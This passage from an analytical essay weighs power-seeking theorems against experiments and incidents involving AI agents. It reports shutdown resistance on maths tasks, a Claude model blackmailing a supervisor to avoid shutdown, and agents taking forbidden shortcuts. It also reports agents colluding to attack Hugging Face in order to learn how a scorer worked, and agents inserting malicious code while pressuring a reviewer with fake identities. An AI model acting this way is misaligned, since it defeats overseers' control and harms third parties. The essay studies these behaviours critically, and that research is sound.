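| The server may help with later work | Takes it | Leaves it | Depends on the story | Takes it |
| The server is useless | Leaves it | Leaves it | Depends on the story | Takes it |
| Same facts, less dramatic wording | No change | No change | Takes it less often | Little change |

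The explanations can also combine, since a model may have learned from human writing that a machine can't finish a task once it has been shut down. The theorems cover many goals, while most experiments give the agent only one, so an agent that resists shutdown to finish maths problems might accept it under most other goals.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. As Thorstad describes them, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

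When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction said that shutdown had priority over literally everything else. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that resistance in Palisade's work reached 97 per cent even under explicit instructions not to interfere.

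Researchers at Google DeepMind blamed the models' resistance to shutdown on ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation, according to BlueDot. The models were told both to finish the maths and to accept shutdown. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the DeepMind team explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. The models always complied when the team asked for shutdown only after the maths was finished.

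These results favour task completion over survival as the explanation for resisting shutdown. A model with a strong drive to survive should resist being wiped at least as much as being shut down, and it would have as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. But a model that obeys a clear instruction may still have identified an advantage in staying on and given more weight to obeying. Researchers could test for this by measuring how forceful an instruction has to be before it works, and whether that changes when shutdown would do more to set back the agent's goal.

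Thorstad argues that shutdown resistance is largely a problem with Grok 4. This is true of the runs in which the prompt included a request to comply, but three models resisted at similar rates when that request was absent. He is right that the task involved no significant harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown to do something catastrophic.

The results could also reflect a habit learned in training, since rewarding correct answers to maths problems might teach a model to get past any interruption. One way to check is to test the same model at several stages of its training, as *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does with OLMo-3. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check.) The paper uses InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks in six groups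 based on the classic convergent drives. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5 for counting it as instrumental.

If the model already showed the behaviour before reinforcement learning, that would suggest imitation. If the behaviour appeared only afterwards, it would more likely be a habit, although the model might also have become better at working out what helps its goal. Testing the model both when the behaviour helps and when it doesn't would distinguish between those two explanations.

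### A simulated struggle for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents run by eight models on a grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. They gave the agents no task in most experiments. Moving and staying put both use energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

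In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent and Flash's to zero, while Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

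Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's fall may reflect genuine survival instincts. Imitation seems a better explanation, because the extra sentence changed the story but not the rules or payoffs. They themselves trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing. The theorems make no clear prediction here, because survival cannot be a means to an agent's goal if the agent has none.

Each model also seems to have had only six trials in each condition, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. A gap at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

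The researchers found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate". A stronger test of whether this behaviour is imitation would keep the payoffs but describe the agents as accounts with balances, so that the prompt didn't mention death.

Another experiment gave agents the task of collecting treasure to the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven models complied in every trial and GPT-4o-mini in half of them. When the route crossed a lethal poison zone, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in only a third of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that these agents put survival before the task. But an agent that died on the way couldn't collect the treasure, so an agent pursuing only the task could also have turned back. Turning back would be much better evidence that the agents put survival first if the poison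 took effect only after they had delivered the treasure.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead despite the poison. These are among the more capable models in the study, so the result doesn't support the idea that a drive to survive grows with capability.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied whether a questionable shortcut was useful. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a virtual machine shuts down or keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or moving credits from another team. Each model ran each of the eight versions of every task three times. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

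The table shows seven of the eight versions, with 210 runs in each. Some rates are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 1.9% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Task described as critical | 1.9% |
| Task described as critical, with existential framing | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
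| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 17.6% |

The agents almost never took a useless shortcut, which is evidence against the explanation that they took shortcuts out of blind habit. They also didn't take the shortcut more often when the wording was more dramatic, as they might have if they were imitating. They took it most often when they could not finish the task without it, which is expected whether they were responding to an instrumental incentive or just trying to complete the task.

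The agents seem more likely to have taken the shortcuts to complete their tasks than to gain later options, because nearly all the shortcuts helped with the task at hand. The record of the run supported this explanation in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those 83 the agent had tried the approved route first. One task comes closer to testing for an interest in later options, because its shortcut is to leave hidden notes for future sessions. That task was not among the three that produced 73 of the 86 cases.

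Two Gemini models took the shortcut in 17 per cent of their runs, and the other eight models took it in 2.2 per cent of theirs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. All the models faced the same incentives, so the difference must come from the models themselves, perhaps from habits or restraints learned in training. In a follow-up that blocked the approved route, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving them an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18, although the shortcut was still just as useful for finishing the task.

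Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that their tasks are short and have no live users, and that their results do not by themselves confirm instrumental convergence. The agent does different work in each of the seven tasks, but its goal is always to complete an assignment. To measure a tendency across goals, researchers would have to keep one environment fixed and give the agent many goals, including some that being shut down would help it achieve. The gridworld experiments of 2022 did something similar by varying the reward function, but they did not use language models.

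### When the agent is part of the story

Some experiments tell the model that it will be shut down. Thorstad describes a scenario in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. An instrumental incentive could explain the threat, since avoiding shutdown would help with many goals. But the emails also set up an obvious blackmail plot, and the model might simply have been continuing the story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that changing how aware models were of being tested affected their behaviour in such scenarios. Another version could test the instrumental explanation by making it clear that blackmail would not prevent the shutdown, so that an agent acting on an instrumental incentive would have no reason to try it.

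*Existential Indifference* describes a test in which Migliarini and colleagues ask a model whether a new system should replace an old one. The model is the old system in one version and the new system in the other. If it exaggerates the costs of switching only when it is the old system, general caution about upgrades cannot explain its answer. The comparison does not rule out that the model is imitating a machine that wants to survive.

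Models sometimes protect each other too. University of California research reported by Fortune (2026) found this more often when a model knew that other models existed. The researchers suggest that models may be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Pursuing the task doesn't explain this behavior well unless the other model's survival helps with the task. Researchers could test for an instrumental incentive by varying whether the protected model would be useful later.

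Training can produce self-preserving talk. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples that treat continued operation as worth preserving. In new scenarios about shutdown and replacement, the effect was strongest in models whose training examples gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing. This shows that the habit can spread to situations outside the training data, though not that commercial models acquired their behaviour this way.

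*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it, but with serious limitations. The label is not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues add that safe experiments on the most dangerous behaviour may never meet that standard.

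### Two incidents on live systems

Incidents on live systems avoid some of this artificiality, but they have no control group. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a target program. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research.

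Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

Hundreds of agents with different tasks sought the same information and access, which resembles instrumental convergence. But they were all trying to get a passing score from the same scorer, and they read and followed one another's messages. They therefore don't count as 700 independent goals, and the proportion that joined is weak evidence of what most goals would lead agents to do.

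The goal of completing their tasks explains why the agents looked for a way to fool the scorer, but not everything they did afterward. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and some crashed or ended their own runs in the process. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, although some of these agents had little to lose because they had almost used up their budgets or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

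METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined the attack because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. That inclination may be a habit from training, which one researcher said had included collaboration in certain cases. It may also imitate human teamwork.

METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. It relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it warns that these agents made mistakes. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If agents that had not been trained to collaborate still risked their own tasks for the group, collaboration training could not be the explanation. Rerunning the benchmark with solvable tasks would show how much of the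 behaviour depended on the agents having no legitimate way to succeed.

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a smaller case that month. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

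In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI believes the agents did all this to complete their task. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to think no solution was possible within the rules. These errors don't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had specifically told them to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people.

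AISI does not yet know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise, so imitation remains a possible explanation. The difference between the models could reflect training or ability, since a less capable agent might not find these routes. The agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems. An agent that wanted access for its own sake might well have done so, which makes a general drive to gather access less likely. If agents still took over outside accounts after solving the challenge, task completion could not explain those takeovers.

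## How much a theorem about a small model says about the real world

Experiments on today's agents can't show how systems that nobody has built yet will behave. The power-seeking theorems might help, because they concern goals in general and not particular machines. But they describe very small worlds, and how much we can learn from them about the real world depends on what we use them for.

### Possibility, mechanism and frequency

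A theorem about a model can prove that something is possible. Critics objected that people who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown are attributing human drives to machines. The eight-state world answers this objection because its agent has no instincts, only a numerical reward for each state, and it still does better by avoiding shutdown under many choices of those rewards. A single such reward function would be enough to show that this is possible, so the argument doesn't need the orbits.

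A theorem can also explain why something happens. An agent that stays on has more states it can settle in, so there is a better chance that it prefers one of them to shutdown. This explanation can be correct even when another factor decides the outcome. For example, higher wages give people a reason to work longer hours, but some people work less when their wages rise because they can afford to.

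The most ambitious use of such a theorem is to predict how often something will happen. In the abstract of his dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction". To draw that conclusion, we would need to know which goals real agents have, how often their surroundings meet the theorems' conditions, and how reliably the agents act on their goals. The theorems also don't prove the premise that most goals conflict with ours.

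### What carries over from a model

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden discusses Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two kinds of people live on the squares of a board, and each person moves if too few neighbours are of their own kind. The board ends up far more segregated than anyone on it wanted. Although the model is unrealistic, Sugden thinks we can reason from model cities to real ones much as we reason from cities we have studied to cities we haven't. The inference is inductive, and its strength depends on how credible the model is. A model is credible if it describes a world that could exist, given what we know about ours.

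By this standard, the theorems are most credible for board games and video games, which have a fixed list of positions, constant rules and a player outside the game. They are much less credible for an office assistant that reads email, installs software and works for people who can change its instructions.

In *If No Capacities Then No Credible Worlds* (2009), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright compares good models to Galileo's experiments with balls rolling down smooth planes. Galileo reduced friction to find out what gravity contributes to the motion, and gravity contributes the same amount when there is more friction. Cartwright doubts that many economic models work this way. Their results often depend on details that the modeller added to get an answer at all, so we have little reason to expect the same results where those details differ.

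In the power-seeking theorems, the value of an extra option looks like gravity, which still acts when other forces are present. In the trust game, the option to take everything is worth having as long as the partner's behaviour stays the same, and the harm comes from the partner's response. The number of states that stand for shutdown looks more like an added detail. Thorstad's Dreamland replaces one state with a dozen and reverses the majority, although nothing an overseer would care about has changed.

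### Proofs that share an assumption

One way to test whether a result depends on such details is to change them and see if the result still holds. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) describes the procedure. Researchers collect several models that give the same result, look for the structure the models share, and then test how far they can vary the rest. For example, in many different models of predators and prey, a poison that kills both leaves prey as a larger share of the survivors.

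The power-seeking proofs pass part of this test. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require the agent to choose optimally, which is an improvement because nobody expects to build an optimal agent.

But the proofs aren't independent in the way Levins had in mind. All five of the main ones start from a finite list fixed in advance, four treat goals alike when they differ only in which outcome gets which value, and Krakovna and Kramar's proof relies on Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. Agreement among the proofs doesn't make the assumptions they share any more reliable.

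### A Bayesian illustration with invented numbers

A theorem is true whatever the world is like, so its truth can't be evidence about real AI systems. What can be evidence is that researchers who tried to model such systems sensibly were able to find a theorem of this kind. Let H be the claim that most capable AI systems will have reason to resist shutdown. Suppose that our prior probability for H is 0.4, and that researchers would find such a theorem with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. Then

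P(H | theorem) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5

The increase is small because researchers have a good chance of finding a theorem even if H is false. They choose the model, including how to represent shutdown. If they would have kept trying models until one worked, that chance might be 0.85 rather than 0.6, and the probability of H would rise only to about 0.41.

Suppose researchers find four more theorems. If each were independent evidence of the same strength as the first, the probability of H would reach about 0.84. But if all five depend on one assumption, the first success makes the others likely whether or not H is true. If the probability of finding each of the four is 0.95 when H is true and 0.9 when it is false, the probability of H rises only from 0.5 to about 0.55.

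The shared assumption also limits how much the theorems can raise the probability of H. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the assumption roughly holds for real systems. If it holds, the theorems raise the probability of H to 0.9, and if it doesn't, they leave it at 0.4. The overall probability of H is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. Further proofs from the same assumption could raise this to at most 0.58, by making H certain if the assumption holds. Evidence that doubled the chance of the assumption to 0.6 would raise the overall probability of H to 0.70. On these numbers, we would learn more by studying real goals and environments than by proving a sixth theorem.

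### What the 2021 paper claimed

Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies because reinforcement learning researchers are trying to make learned policies closer to optimal. They also thought more complex environments probably have stronger power-seeking incentives, because there are usually many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few ways for it not to be.

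A critic on an online forum, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper, thought its title could still suggest that it proves a core argument for existential risk from AI. The critic counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and found no simple description of the environments the main claim covers. Turner replied that he had already hedged more carefully than most work he could recall. He compared the theory to a hammer he used regularly and that worked well for him.

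The critic also proposed a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. If the player dies now, the game ends on one particular screen. If the player survives, no strategy can guarantee any particular final screen, because the screen includes the ghost's position. Corollary 6.14 requires at least two end states that the player can reach with certainty, so it no longer applies.

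Most goals can still favour survival when the proof no longer applies. In an invented example, an agent that survives chooses between two strategies, each of which leads with equal probability to any of its own four final screens. Each goal gives the nine screens, including the one for immediate death, values drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Dying immediately is then best for about 40 per cent of goals, compared with one third if each strategy led to a single screen for certain. This calculation depends on a distribution over goals, which the original theorem did not need.

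The critic was right that nobody should cite the paper as proof of an argument for catastrophe. A reader who sees only the title cannot know the technical meanings of "tend" and "power".

### Turner's later view

Another critic told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and we don't need it to make predictions. The critic knew almost nothing about the best way to play the strategy game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world. Turner defended simplified models as a first step. He added that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that it can do better than being shut down. If people can see this for most goals, he argued, a more intelligent agent can see it too.

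The critic replied that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions used to train it. For instance, networks might learn to follow rules easily but have great difficulty learning to plan.

Turner later agreed, adding a note to the exchange that the critic had been very right and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about the goals inside a planner, defined over the planner's own concepts, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. A revised version of the 2021 paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, says in a footnote that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The footnote adds that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes not.

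The change matters because reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. A child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to want praise, come to love music, or practise out of habit. The theorems apply to the first two cases if she plans ahead, but not to the third. To apply them to an AI system, we would have to show that it plans, find out which outcomes it distinguishes when planning, and show that its possible goals are varied enough for a count of them to be informative.

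In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into a capable agent, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If so, most settings of the reward would produce agents that seek power. Researchers could test this claim about how training works, but the theorem does not establish it.

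### What permuted goals tell us

Thorstad's main objection concerns the counting. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes two ways to read the claim that most rearrangements of a goal favour staying on.

The claim could be about how a given agent will behave. But the agent maximises its own reward function, not the rearranged ones in the orbit. Any uncertainty it has about its reward is already part of its beliefs, so the orbit adds nothing. The claim could instead be about agents that designers might easily have built. In that case, an agent's acceptance of shutdown would be a matter of luck, because slightly different training could have given it one of the many goals that favour resisting.

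Thorstad denies that the agent has to be lucky. In his example of the old lady, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers is mathematically trivial, but moral learning doesn't work that way. The swap gives a person who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have become that person, even with different parents and a different upbringing.

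The same point can be illustrated without morality, using a game from an online discussion. The game lasts up to a million steps, the agent can end it at any step, and each possible goal rewards ending it at one particular step. At step 436, 999,564 goals favour carrying on and one favours stopping. But a developer who wants the agent to stop at step 436 can reward it for doing so, and the number of goals that favour carrying on is no reason to expect this to fail.

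Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe. He points out that designers set the weights, so they could give a large one to the region where humans live, and the agent would then move resources into it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the agent would still fill the region with 1s. The designers have to get the content of the goal right as well as its weight.

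The objection is strongest when designers have thought about the outcome. Thorstad has a definite attitude to robbery, but a company that trains a robot to deliver parcels might forget about shutdown. That error is much more likely than a random rearrangement of values. A robot that cares only about parcels may well have a reason to stay on, but we can argue this without using orbits.

### Does the count shift the burden of proof?

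A defender can answer that we can use the count to decide what to assume before we know anything about an agent's goal. Turner and colleagues similarly write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where their conditions hold. Someone who claims that an unknown agent will accept shutdown would then have to give a reason.

It is reasonable to demand a reason, but ignorance about an agent's goal is hard to turn into a number, because the count of possible goals depends on how they are described. "Fruit" is one goal on one list and three on another that separates apples, pears and plums. A person who knew nothing about the agent's goal would have no basis for preferring either list.

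We also know more than this about any system that somebody has trained. Turner and colleagues say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Developers first train language models on human writing, which teaches the models what shutdown is and why people might want it. In recent experiments, agents behaved very differently from one another under the same incentives, which counting goals cannot explain.

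Another invented example shows that the count would still matter if the developers' tests missed most systems that resist shutdown. Suppose the count gives odds of nine to one that a system will resist shutdown, and every system that would accept shutdown passes the tests. If only 1 per cent of resisting systems also pass, a system that passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being one that resists. If 80 per cent of resisting systems pass, perhaps because they behave differently when they recognise a test, the chance is about 88 per cent.

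The burden-of-proof reply is therefore most persuasive about situations unlike those in training, where good behaviour so far is weak evidence. But knowing how an agent was trained can also give a developer reason to worry, without counting how many goals favour seeking power. For example, an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks may learn to get past interruptions.

### Which predictions gain from the theorems

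The table shows how much the theorems should raise our confidence in some predictions. A prediction they don't support may still be true, but we need other reasons to believe it.

| Prediction | Gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A system that plans can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct to survive | Much | One sound example is enough |
| In a game with fixed rules, skilled agents with widely varied goals will mostly avoid ending the game at once | Much | The game is close to the world in the proofs |
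| A system that behaved well in training will resist shutdown in a new situation | Little | The chance depends on which goals training favours |
| A particular language-model agent will resist shutdown | Little | Good tests of that agent outweigh any count of goals |
| Agents will take resources that people need | Little | The proof covers resources that pay for themselves when nobody can retaliate elsewhere |
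| The choice that most known goals favour will stay the same as new outcomes appear | Nothing | A few discoveries can reverse the majority |
| AI systems will probably disempower humanity | Nothing | No theorem estimates how far real agents would go or whether they would succeed |
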